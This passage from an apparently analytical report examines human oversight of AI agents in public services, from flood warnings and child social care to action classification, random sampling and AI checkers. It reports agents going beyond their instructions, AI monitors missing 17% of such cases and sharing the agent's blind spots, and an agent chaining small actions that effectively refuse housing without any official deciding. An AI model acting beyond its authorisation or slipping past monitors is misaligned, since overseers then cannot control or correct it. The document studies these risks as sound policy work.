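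The law may limit what a standing authorisation can cover. Texas reserves the power to order an evacuation for local officials, so under an agreed rule, software there could probably advise people to move uphill but could not order them to evacuate. Before the flood season, the county's lawyers should determine whether a county judge could sign an order in advance that takes effect when the river reaches a certain level.

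### When nobody answers

Under Kerr County's emergency plan, the most senior county commissioner was supposed to take over if the judge was away. Sources disagree about who should have replaced the coordinator. The investigators' report names the fire marshal as next in line, while KSAT says that the judge should have designated someone. A plan that careful readers interpret differently is little help to a dispatcher who needs to know at 4 a.m. who is in charge.

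A deputy needs to know that they are on duty. An official going off duty should name a replacement, and the approval layer should treat the first official as responsible until the replacement accepts. If nobody accepts by the evening, the software can alert people while they are still awake. The office should also ring everyone on the list at 3 a.m. once or twice a year to find out who answers.

In an emergency, the software should ring everyone with authority at once and accept the first answer. Ringing four people in turn and waiting five minutes for each could take 20 minutes. If three deputies each have a 70% chance of waking up and answering, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one answers is about 97%. However, a storm that takes down one phone mast may cut off all three. Kerr County had poor mobile coverage, and its overloaded emergency lines sent calls to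 other counties. At least one deputy should therefore live outside the area likely to flood and be reachable by radio or satellite phone. A neighbouring county's duty officer would be a good choice, if both counties arrange the legal authority beforehand.

If nobody answers, the delay test still applies, but with a much larger t. On the invented city's figures, waiting 20 minutes for an approver is worthwhile only if the warning has less than a one-in-three chance of being right. The forecasters faced a similar choice at about 4 a.m., when they wanted somebody in Kerr County to tell them what was happening upstream but could reach neither the coordinator nor the sheriff's office. They upgraded the warning anyway, based on radar and rain gauges. They had the authority to do so, which an agent lacks unless officials have given it a standing authorisation.

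Acting by default is much harder to justify when the action could hurt someone. Opening a reservoir's gates may save one village and flood another. Sending every boat to one street leaves none for the next call. Before taking such actions, the agent should keep trying to reach someone who can approve them. Meanwhile, it should do what it already has permission to do, such as warning people that the river is rising, waking the boat crews and moving buses to high ground. These steps shorten the response to a flood and do little harm if none comes.

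### Choices to settle in public

Suppose one boat can reach either a care home with 12 residents who cannot walk or a street where 30 people could wait upstairs for a few hours. An agent instructed to rescue as many people as possible will send the boat to the street, while one instructed to start with those least able to help themselves will send it to the care home. If nobody else has chosen between these rules, the person who wrote the agent's instructions has made the choice, perhaps without noticing.

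The city should settle such questions before an emergency, through a consultation and a council vote, and publish the answers. It needs to decide who is evacuated first, whether officials may search health and social-services records for people who cannot drive, and how much danger rescuers should accept. The 20 minutes in the delay test is also a public choice about how many false alarms residents will accept in return for earlier warnings. People who live beside the river may choose differently from people on the hill.

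Officials who leave these choices until the emergency may disagree when time is short. In Kerr County, text messages show that about 11 hours after the first emergency call, officials were arguing about whether to focus on evacuating the surviving campers or searching for the missing. They did not know how many children were missing, so better information would have resolved part of the argument, but an order of priorities agreed in advance would have given them a starting point.

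No published rule will cover everything, so the authorisation also has to specify when a decision goes back to a person. Missing data is the most dangerous case. The gauge at Hunt recorded its last reading at 5:10 a.m., with the river at 37.52 feet. Software designed to treat missing readings as a sign that the river was no longer rising might have stopped sending warnings near the peak of the flood. The software should instead continue the warnings already in force and alert the duty officer that the gauge has stopped reporting.

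The agent should also go back to a person when the evidence conflicts, when the water reaches streets outside the agreed map, when an evacuation route is blocked, or when the boats run out. It should ask a question a tired official can answer quickly. "The bridge is closed. Send the buses by the north road, which adds 25 minutes?" is better than a ten-page update. If the care home has only 20 minutes before the water arrives, the screen should show that too, because the official may decide to move the residents upstairs instead.

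## What should people decide in services for children and young people?

Services for children rarely have to act within minutes, as a flood warning officer does, but a mistake can follow a child for years. Council social care departments in England support around 400,000 children on any given day, according to the UK government's *Children’s Social Care National Framework*. They and the services around them could use AI for four quite different tasks:

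| Task | Likely benefit | Likely harm | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on education and work | Detailed, patient advice at any hour | Outdated advice, or advice that narrows someone's ambitions with nobody there to notice | The young person chooses what to apply for |
| Writing case notes | Social workers spend less time typing | A false statement enters a record that others rely on | The social worker who was present confirms what was said |
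| Identifying who may need support | Help arrives before a crisis | A child who needs help gets none, or a family faces an unnecessary investigation | Officials choose the threshold, and a professional decides what to do about each child |
| Decisions about protection or care | A fuller file, ready sooner | A child stays in danger, or loses their family without good reason | An authorised official or a court makes the decision |

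Information can pass from one task to another. A 17-year-old who asks a careers agent about apprenticeships might mention sleeping on a friend's sofa. If the agent passes that on, the remark could put the teenager on a list for early help, appear in a social worker's notes and eventually affect a decision about housing or care.

### The UK's careers agent

The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* set out the original plan in August 2025. An agent would help young people take the next step in their education, find a suitable apprenticeship and get careers advice. Using it would be optional. The government planned to evaluate each stage before starting the next, and a national rollout could begin from late 2027.

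The plan then widened to job seekers in general. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot the assistant, which is supposed to remember earlier conversations and direct people to the right services. Users can control what it remembers and opt out at any time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected a pilot later that year (*Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*).

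In June the government announced an online trial, lasting about three months, of an AI assistant with a CV-writing tool (Dartford, *Starmer to pledge no community is left behind in the 'tech revolution'*). This is probably the same project, although the article doesn't name the company that built the assistant. Opposition politicians replied that unemployed people needed jobs more than an app. Even good advice about apprenticeships won't help much where employers aren't offering them.

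Helping someone write a CV is very different from dealing with public services on their behalf. In July 2026 the government was still "exploring how agentic AI could deliver even greater benefits" in its app, according to Cummings's *GOV.UK app* (2026). In a separate project in Liverpool, government engineers will spend 12 months from January 2027 building tools for people aged 16 to 24 and their advisers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). Trained professionals will make all decisions about a young person's support.

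The government does not appear to have published an evaluation of the careers agent. The closest evidence comes from GOV.UK Chat, a simpler chatbot that answers questions from official guidance. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how often the answers are right. A careers agent needs a harder test still, because a young person may not discover for a year that a course was a poor choice. An evaluation should follow users long enough to find out whether they started a course or job and stayed in it, and how they compared with similar people who saw a human adviser.

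### Actions that need the young person's permission

An official's approval protects public money and the integrity of the service, but it does not make an application the young person's own. If an agent applies for a bricklaying apprenticeship because the applicant once said they liked being outdoors, a careers adviser's approval does not replace asking the applicant whether they want it.

In research for the UK government's AI Studio, Downs, in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, interviewed people who already act on others' behalf, such as carers, advisers and charity workers. Downs concluded that agents should act with the user's permission, keep planning separate from doing, and make the limits on data sharing clear. A careers service could apply those principles like this:

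| Action | The young person's permission | An official's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Compare courses or explain entry requirements | Choosing to use the agent is enough | Not needed for each answer |
| Remember grades, interests or a health condition | Needed, with a way to delete them | Not needed for each user |
| Send an application to a college or employer | Needed, after reading the final version | Not needed |
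| Tell a college about a disability or time in care | Needed each time | Needed if the information comes from official records |
| Pay a discretionary travel grant | Needed for the application | Needed for the payment |
| Ask a youth worker to get in touch | Needed, unless there is a serious concern about safety | Needed |
| Contact a parent | Normally needed | Needed, after a check that contact is safe |

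Only the last four rows involve both people, and in an emergency a professional may have to act without the young person's agreement. A young person who says that a parent is hurting them can't always veto a referral to child protection. The agent should explain this before it asks about their home life, because a child might not ask for help again if the service promises secrecy and then breaks that promise.

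Permission also differs from consent as a legal basis for using personal data. Public bodies often can't rely on consent, because a person who needs a service may not feel free to refuse. They usually rely on a legal duty or public task instead. The service should ask before it sends an application, even if the law would let it process the data without asking.

Downs notes that parents often help children deal with government. A parent who helps a 16-year-old fill in a form should not automatically get access to everything the teenager has told the agent. The agent could give each of them a separate login and let the young person choose what to share.

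### Allegheny's risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline with a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool searches administrative records and produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will later remove the child from home. It is a predictive tool rather than an agent, so it doesn't plan steps, interview the caller or open an investigation. The county investigates cases with the highest scores by default, but a supervisor can overrule that default.

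For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault caused some of its inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores shown with recalculated ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was a wrong estimate of risk, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

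This result counts against Green's doubts about human oversight, but the screeners had also heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records. A housing official who sees only an agent's summary has no independent source of information. The study also covered only one tool in one county, and a wrong score is not the same as a wrong decision, so its results can't be used to estimate the share of wrong decisions that reviewers would catch.

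*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of screening decisions. It estimated that if the tool had decided alone, the county's investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' judgement, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for information the tool didn't have. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, far more often than the Polish job-centre clerks overruled their questionnaire.

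The 20-point figure comes from a simulation, because the county never let the tool decide alone. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that screeners chose the right children, and the results on accuracy were less clear. Researchers can't look up which children were in danger, so they rely on later events, such as another report or a removal from home, which depend partly on the county's own decisions. But when the county supplied corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis and reached the same main conclusion about disparities.

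The county has revised the tool since those early years, so neither study measures how it performs now. Its present status is also hard to establish. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, March 2026) describes it as supporting child welfare screening, but only in one sentence of an opinion article. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. In 2022, Oregon stopped using a tool inspired by Allegheny's.

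### Nevada's threshold

Unlike Allegheny, where a person considers each call, Nevada has used a score to decide which pupils are considered at all. The state gives schools extra money for pupils it classes as "at risk". It used to identify them mainly by low family income, and counted more than 270,000. It then switched to a machine-learning score that used information such as attendance and grades to predict which pupils might not finish school, and counted only those who scored below a threshold. The total fell to fewer than 65,000, as *The New York Times* reported in October 2024.

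Schools therefore stopped receiving this money for at least 205,000 children, about three-quarters of the original group, many of whom were still poor. A pupil with good attendance and decent grades could fall outside the new definition even if the extra support was the reason for both.

The argument for the change was reasonable. Income is a crude measure of who will struggle at school, and a state can spend more per pupil if fewer qualify for support. But the score can't settle whom the state should help. Two people could agree on a pupil's chance of graduating and still disagree about whether a poor child who is doing well should get support.

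Adding an official to review each pupil would not have solved the problem. If the official reviewed only the 65,000 pupils below the threshold, the official would never see the other 205,000. Reviewing those pupils as well, for ten minutes each, would take about 34,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people.

The authorised decision-maker should approve the threshold itself, but only after seeing how many children would lose support, which schools they attend, and how the result changes if the threshold moves slightly. Staff should also read the files of a random sample of these children. Schools need a way to nominate pupils not identified by the score, and the state could keep the old funding in place for a year while they do so.

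The same precautions apply to Liverpool's plan to combine public records to find young people who need support. Professionals will decide what help to offer, but they can't help someone the system never flags. It could miss a teenager who has moved between three councils, who may have the most serious problems but the least information on file.

### AI-written social work notes

Thousands of social workers and their managers across the UK use AI tools every day, according to Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026). A typical tool records a conversation, transcribes it and turns the transcript into a case note or assessment. The tools are appealing because social workers spend more time than necessary on case recording, as the National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* points out.

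A pilot in Swindon's adult social care service cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5 hours, according to government figures in News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). The assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The figures don't show how much of the remaining time went on checking, or how many mistakes were left. The shorter conversation is a doubtful benefit in children's services, because a frightened child may take 40 minutes to say anything important.

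*Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is less reassuring. It draws on interviews with 39 social workers from 17 councils. One described a summary that reported suicidal thoughts when the person had not mentioned suicide. Another described a transcript that turned a child's account of parents fighting into nonsense. Some social workers spent only a couple of minutes checking a draft, while others spent up to an hour. Interviews can't establish how often such errors occur, but these were serious. A two-minute check could easily miss the invented suicidal thoughts because they would look plausible in a case note.

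People also miss nonsensical sentences, which are easier to catch. In *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026), a case about whether three children should go into care, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to generate an entire report from her notes. Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including one saying that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She maintained that the conclusions were her own. The Family Court gave her evidence no significant weight, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026). The court was concerned about a lack of rigour in her evidence as well as her use of AI.

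The court distinguished low-risk uses, such as transcription and spelling, from high-risk ones that need more careful checking. This distinction is sensible for an expert's report, but the interviews suggest that transcription isn't always low-risk. If the tool transcribes a child's words incorrectly, even a perfect summary of the transcript will be wrong.

The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), issued jointly with the health department on 20 November, is the first national guidance to cover both children's and adults' services in England, and is non-statutory. The UK government's earlier call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children’s social care*, acknowledged that officials had limited information on how social workers were using these tools. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* warns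 that commercial models may reinforce inequity and found that awareness of this was low.

### How one wrong note spreads

Suppose the youth worker in the housing case asks the applicant about self-harm, and the applicant answers, "Not any more, that was when I was 13." The AI tool writes "Applicant reports self-harm." The youth worker is late for another visit and saves the note.

A month later, a social worker copies the sentence into a referral. The school adds it to its file. When the housing agent searches the records, it finds three documents that mention self-harm and reports that three services have recorded a current risk. The hostel, which has no staff at night, refuses the booking. An official who checks the agent's sources will find three real documents that agree, although they all rely on the same mistaken sentence.

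Small error rates matter because a child's file can grow for years. If one note in 100 contains a serious mistake that nobody catches, a file with 50 notes has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Social workers can best catch errors in a note on the day of the conversation, while they still remember it. A manager who reads the note a month later can check its grammar and logic but did not hear the conversation. Councils should therefore allow time for checking as part of the visit, even if that reduces the saving they report. The social worker should check statements that could change a decision, such as those about violence, self-harm, medication and who lives in the home, against the recording or their own notes. Anyone who copies a statement should include its date and original source, so that an agent can recognise when three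 copies come from the same note.

Children and families can catch mistakes that professionals miss. A social worker could read the main points back to the child at the end of a visit or on the next one. Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate data about them corrected, and the organisation must normally report the correction to everyone it gave the data to. In the invented case, correcting only the youth worker's file would leave two wrong copies for the agent to find.

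### Children's rights and limits on data

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. It also gives children who can form their own views the right to express those views in all matters that affect them. Adults must give the views weight according to the child's age and maturity. The convention doesn't give the child the final decision, and it doesn't bind the United States, which has signed but never ratified it.

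An agent can support a child's right to be heard by explaining a decision in simpler words or translating it, but predicting what the child would say does not satisfy that right. If a summary contains six professionals' opinions and nothing from the child, the official should treat it as incomplete.

Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that a solely automated decision "should not concern a child". The EU's data protection authorities don't read this as an absolute ban, because Article 22 itself has no separate rule for children. They advise organisations to make such decisions about children only when necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare, and with suitable safeguards.

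Limits on sharing data must still allow professionals to protect children. UK data protection law permits them to share information without consent when a child may be at risk, and a social worker who withholds a warning from the police can do great harm. This justifies sharing relevant facts about a particular child, but not giving a careers agent permanent access to every social care file.

In Liverpool, the partners must agree data-sharing terms and complete privacy assessments before they use personal information. The Department for Education's *New CCTV pilot and guidance to keep children safe in nurseries* gives nursery staff a simpler rule, which is never to upload identifiable photos of children to AI tools. An approval layer could enforce such rules for an agent. For example, it might let the careers agent confirm that someone qualifies for a care leaver's bursary without seeing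 why they went into care.

### Should a caseworker meet the child first?

A natural safeguard is to require a caseworker to meet the child before anyone authorises a serious decision, such as removing the child from home, returning them to a parent or refusing them emergency housing. The meeting provides evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's summary or old records.

In the housing case, the official might find the line about the aunt's flat and conclude that the applicant has somewhere to go. The official could learn from a conversation that the aunt rang the parents on the second night and told them where their child was. Searching the records would not have revealed this because nobody had written it down.

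Section 47 of the Children Act 1989 already requires an English council investigating whether a child is suffering significant harm to take reasonably practicable steps to see the child, unless it is satisfied that it has enough information. Agents could weaken this protection without any change in the law, because the long, well-organised files they can produce make it easier for a council to feel satisfied that it has enough.

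In 2011 Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services in England, examined 67 reviews of cases involving a child's death, serious harm or other serious concerns. A recurring problem was that professionals had not seen the child often enough or asked about the child's views and feelings. The reviews covered cases that had gone badly, so they can't show how much harm meeting the child prevents.

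A caseworker can meet a child and still miss abuse. Social workers visited six-year-old Arthur Labinjo-Hughes in April 2020 and found no safeguarding concerns, two months before his father's partner murdered him. Children may be too young to explain, too frightened to speak, or under pressure from an adult in the next room. Repeated interviews can also distress them. The caseworker needs the skill to talk to the child and, where possible, the chance to do so alone.

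If each meeting took two hours with travel, meeting all 40 of the housing office's daily applicants would take 80 hours, the full working day of about 11 officials. If meetings were held only for serious decisions, and five of the 40 were serious, they would take 10 hours. The authorising official doesn't have to attend every meeting, but should speak to the person who did and not rely on an AI summary of the visit.

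Delay can be more dangerous than a poor decision. If nobody can meet the 17-year-old until Monday, a strict rule requiring a meeting first would leave them without a room for three nights. The office should book a room for the weekend on the evidence it has, and hold the meeting before it decides on a longer stay. A refusal could send the applicant back to a violent home, so the office should not refuse until someone has spoken to them, by phone if necessary, and it should provide a room in the meantime.

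Removing a child from home is much harder to treat as temporary, even for one night, but sometimes it can't wait. Under English law, the police can keep a child in a safe place for up to 72 hours, and a court can make an emergency protection order for up to eight days and extend it once by up to seven more. These periods give a caseworker time to meet the child before a court decides on anything longer.

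## Which actions can proceed without individual approval?

Most of what a public office does, such as sorting letters, moving appointments and renewing permits, is far less serious than taking a child away from home. An official who has to approve all of these routine actions has less time for decisions like that. Governments broadly accept that some actions can go ahead without individual approval, but they choose those actions in different ways.

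### Where governments draw the line

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 it said it would move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government expects lower costs and faster services, and will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). In May the Cabinet told each ministry to form a team, led by its minister, to set targets and measure progress (Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*).

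The first four federal agents were more modest than the plan, helping staff with purchasing, tax audits, customers' questions and technical support (The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026)). Some emirates have gone further. Abu Dhabi's services platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments, and in July an agent in Ajman renewed a trade licence, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). In November the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims for half of operations to use models "supported by" agents (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). This target is looser than the plan's because an office could meet it with assistants that never act alone.

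Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. They excluded the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high. He also called any agent's decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line". Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and both people and AI systems audit it continuously (Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*). These logs can help an auditor find a mistake, but logging doesn't stop an agent from acting, so a wrongly cancelled licence stays cancelled until somebody notices.

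Ankur Saini, the US transport official who called people the "limiting factor", argues that agents should take some actions without approval because of the volume of work. One of the agencies he works for handles about 500,000 inspections of lorry companies a year and believes that many fraudulent companies still escape it. An agent could request documents from a company without waiting for a member of staff. For uses like this, Saini sees no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", although he would hand over only "benign decisions". Other officials quoted by FedScoop disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her department would never remove people from the process.

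By contrast, the Government of Canada requires confirmation of any action that changes a system's state, unless the action has demonstrably low impact and is trivial to reverse. The word "demonstrably" implies that the department must prove the impact is low. Saini's document requests might well pass this test, since the agency can withdraw a mistaken request, but ordering a company's lorries off the road would not.

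The larger difference is that the UAE's mapping sorts whole services, while Canada's test applies to single actions. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Renewing a passport for someone whose details haven't changed is probably low-risk. But a lorry driver who is refused renewal could lose a job abroad, and that refusal would cross the red line even though the service was described as low-risk.

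Work permits are an even harder case. A UAE system that evaluates applicants' skills, education and experience was due to start in May (Khaleej Times' *UAE to use AI, robotics to screen work permit applicants from May* (2026)). The system stays within the red line only if officials decide each application themselves rather than following its assessment almost every time, as the lender did with SCHUFA's credit score.

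### The case against the UAE plan

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, called the plan "reckless" soon after the April announcement. They make three main arguments. First, an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one person. Second, each of an agent's steps builds on the last, so it may be impossible to trace the cause of the harm. Third, a person whose benefit stops has to prove that the machine was wrong, which is hardest for people with little time, money or legal help.

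The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected about 35,000 families, by one count. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion. Algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho cut disabled people's home care by 20% to 50%.

None of these systems was an AI agent. Robodebt's central fault was an unlawful way of calculating debts, and officials could have made the same mistake by hand, though more slowly. The examples are therefore better evidence of the danger of scale than of any danger specific to agents. The red line Al Olama described six months later would also exclude most of the decisions in these examples if ministries applied it strictly.

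The critics are still right that a minister judged on fast adoption has a reason to classify a borderline service as low-risk. Someone with no stake in the adoption target should therefore classify services and publish the results.

### Five factors

In *Is government ready for AI that acts, not just advises?*, an article by the software company SAS in GovInsider, the company's Ensley Tan suggests that agents should start with "process friction, not public authority". He would be much more cautious about benefits, licences and investigations, which is notable because SAS sells such systems. But friction and authority are often difficult to separate. For example, an applicant may see the closing of an inactive file as a refusal, even though the office considers it housekeeping.

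A housing office could instead ask five questions about each type of action:

- How badly could a mistake affect someone's rights, safety, income or home?
- Can staff fully undo the action at little cost to that person?
- How many people could one mistake affect?
- How uncertain are the facts, the rule and the agent's record on similar cases?
- Would the person find out about the mistake and be able to contest it before it did harm?

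The office shouldn't add up the answers. If it scored each factor from 1 to 5, refusing one teenager a room might get 5 for rights, 4 for reversibility and 1 for each of the others, a total of 12. Sending 8,000 tenants a newsletter with a misprint might get 5 for numbers, 4 for reversibility and 1 for each of the others, which is also 12.

It is safer to treat the first two factors as conditions, so that an action can proceed without individual approval only if a mistake would have a slight effect and staff could reverse it. Even then, the other three factors can require approval or another safeguard. If one mistake could affect many people, an official approves the action once for the whole group. If the facts conflict or the agent has no record on that type of case, an official approves each action until the agent has a record. If the person affected would never learn about a mistake, the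 office has to tell them what the agent did or check more of the cases itself.

In the table, "proceed" means that the agent acts without individual approval and officials check a sample afterwards. The law may still require a person to decide.

| Action | Effect of a mistake | Reversible? | People affected | Uncertainty | Contestable in time? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming mail | Usually slight | Yes | One | Low | No, the sender won't know | Proceed, but flag urgent letters |
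| Remind an applicant about a missing document | Slight | Yes | One | Low | Yes | Proceed |
| Move an appointment at the applicant's request | Slight | Yes | One | Low | Yes | Proceed |
| Renew a parking permit with unchanged details | Slight | Yes | One | Low | Yes | Proceed |
| Change an applicant's address | Possibly serious | No | One household | Medium | No | Applicant confirms, then an official approves |
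| Reorder the housing queue | Possibly serious | No | Everyone who moves down | High | No | Approve the ranking rule and any delay past a deadline |
| Send a rent notice to 8,000 tenants | Moderate | No | 8,000 | Low | Yes | Approve once, with the text and recipients |
| Close an application after no reply | Serious | Partly | One household | High | Often not | Approve each |
| Suspend rent support over suspected fraud | Serious | No | One household | High | Rarely | Approve each |
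| Refuse emergency housing | Serious | No | One household | High | Rarely | Approve each, after speaking to the applicant |

Sorting mail stays near the top even though misfiling a letter can have serious consequences. If a youth worker writes that a child is in danger and the agent files the letter under "general correspondence", nobody may open it for a week. Having a person read every letter first would remove the benefit of automated sorting, so the office should set the agent to send any letter that mentions danger, eviction or a deadline to a person, even if most of these letters are routine.

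A change of address is riskier, though it looks just as clerical. If an agent updates the record from an email, it could send the hostel's address to whoever wrote the email, and correcting the record would not undo that disclosure. The applicant should confirm the change through the old contact details, unless those are also unsafe.

Reordering the queue poses a different problem because an official can't sensibly approve hundreds of small moves a day. A single move from 40th to 43rd place may make no difference, but it matters if it leaves someone without a room on Friday night. The official should approve the ranking rule in advance and see every application that would miss a deadline because of it.

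For renewals and simple entitlements, the office can let the agent approve applications but not refuse them. Wrongly refusing to renew a parking permit may stop a carer from reaching a patient, whereas wrongly renewing one costs the city a little money. Most decisions would still be fast because most renewals are straightforward, but people with complicated lives will wait longer because the agent will refer more of their cases to staff. The office should compare waiting times across groups, and should not treat a referral as a sign that something is wrong with the applicant.

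### Small actions that add up

An agent can effectively refuse someone housing without issuing a formal refusal. Suppose it sends a reminder to an applicant's old address. When no reply arrives, it marks the applicant as unresponsive, moves the application down the queue, and cancels an appointment. Each action would probably pass the test for proceeding without individual approval, but together they leave the applicant without help, and no official has made a decision.

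Canada's fictional service agent caused the same kind of problem when its drafts triggered ticket closures. To catch such problems, the approval layer has to keep a running record for each person as well as for each action. The housing office could require approval after two unfavourable actions in 30 days, or before any action that would leave an applicant with no appointment, no open request and no next step. That would stop the sequence no later than the cancelled appointment, when an official could still phone the applicant.

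The record must cover every agent the office uses. If one agent sends reminders and another manages appointments, their combined total could reach the limit even though neither reaches it alone.

### Ten officials and 10,000 cases

Suppose a city's agents handle 10,000 cases a week, slightly more than the average number of inspections at Saini's agency. Ten officials each have 36 hours a week to review them, or 360 hours in total, which allows about two minutes per case. A proper review takes 10 minutes, so reviewing every case properly would take 1,667 hours a week and require about 46 officials.

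If the city classifies the actions first, it might send 1,500 cases for individual approval. At 10 minutes per case, these take 250 hours, and the remaining 110 hours are enough to check 660 of the other 8,500 cases.

Nobody reads the remaining 7,840 cases. Whether this is better than spending two minutes on every case depends on how much an official can notice in that time. An official would probably miss an omission like the aunt's flat, so the city loses very little protection on the cases it doesn't review and gains a proper review of the serious ones.

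### What 660 clean cases prove

Officials must choose the 660 cases at random, because they can infer little about the rest from a sample of convenient or suspicious ones. If the true share of cases with a serious error is x, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − x)^660, which falls to 5% when x is about 0.45%. If officials find no serious errors in a week's sample, the city can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.45%.

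Even if a sample contains no serious mistakes, 0.45% of the 8,500 cases, or about 39 households a week, could still suffer one. That might be acceptable for appointments that staff can rebook, but it would be intolerable for refusals of emergency housing, which is one reason to keep refusals among the 1,500.

The calculation also assumes that the officials recognise every error in the cases they open. If they catch only 40% of those errors, the upper limit rises to about 1.1%, or 96 cases a week. To find out which figure to use, the city needs to plant known errors in some cases and count how many the officials catch.

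A low overall error rate can hide frequent errors in a small group. If 200 of the 8,500 cases concern young people leaving care, the sample will contain about 16 of them. Finding no errors in those 16 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 17% for the group. The city should draw a separate, larger sample from any group for whom mistakes would be especially harmful.

If the officials find one serious error, the best single estimate is about 13 such errors among the 8,500, but the cause matters more than the number. If the agent misread a new form, staff should find and correct every case that used that form, because a sample protects people outside it only when the office follows up in this way.

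### Watching the agent as it works

Officials on the loop can intervene sooner than officials who check a sample, but they can't watch everything. Spread over a 40-hour week, 8,500 actions come to one every 17 seconds, which is too fast for one person to examine each approval.

Software can monitor an agent's totals. If an agent normally closes 10 files a day and suddenly closes 300, the software can pause it and alert an official. This works well for sudden faults but badly for steady ones, such as an agent ignoring relatives since its first day, because they never produce a spike.

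The person affected by an agent's action can sometimes monitor it. According to WAM, the UAE's guide for designing these services, issued in August, tells agencies to get the customer's consent before an agent acts and to inform the customer afterwards. A shop owner will notice if an agent is about to renew the licence for a shop that closed last year, but customers are less able to notice that an agent has applied the wrong rule to them.

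### Letting another AI system check

A second AI system can check all 8,500 cases without getting tired. *Approval is not oversight*, an article by the software vendor Unless, describes a programming trial in which Anthropic tested an automated check in Claude Code with 1,053 paid testers. People approved 97% of the requests they saw and caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a person had already approved, and people blocked six that it would have allowed.

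Those results come from the company that sells both the agent and the check. A checker can often detect a dangerous command from the command itself, as when it deletes a folder. A bad case file may be harder to detect because the missing fact, such as that the applicant has an aunt, may appear nowhere in what the checker reads.

In Anthropic's own tests, the checking system missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions (Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*). The company said the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. The low rate of false alarms is still useful, because at 0.4% a checker would wrongly send officials about 34 of the 8,500 cases each week, which would take them less than six hours.

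An AI checker may make the same mistake as the agent it checks, for the same reason. Suppose the agent makes 40 serious errors a week. A checker that catches 89% of them misses about four. But if 20 of the errors come from a summary that the checker also relies on, it may catch none of those. Even if it still catches 89% of the rest, it would miss about 22 in total, and its logs would record every case as checked.

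The city can reduce this overlap by giving the checker the original records and a different question, such as "Which relatives do these records mention?" A model from another developer may help too, although developers train their models on much of the same text. Before relying on the checker, officials should test whether it catches omissions they have deliberately introduced. They should let the checker stop an action or refer it to a person, but never approve one that the classification reserves for an official.

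### Widening permission

A new agent has no track record, so its performance on every type of action is highly uncertain at first. The housing office could begin by having the agent draft actions while officials do the work themselves, then let it act with approval, and finally let it act alone on the types of case it has handled well. The Government of Canada recommends increasing an agent's autonomy gradually in this way, starting with narrow permissions.

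Anthropic's use of Claude Code shows why offices will want to let agents do more without individual approval. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises Anthropic's study. The same summary reports that only 0.8% of actions through the company's public service were irreversible, but at that rate 8,500 cases a week would still mean 68 irreversible actions.

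The amount of evidence the office needs depends on the error rate it can accept. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, it must check about 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no serious errors. At 660 cases a week, that takes five weeks. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it must check about 30,000 cases with the same result, which takes most of a year.

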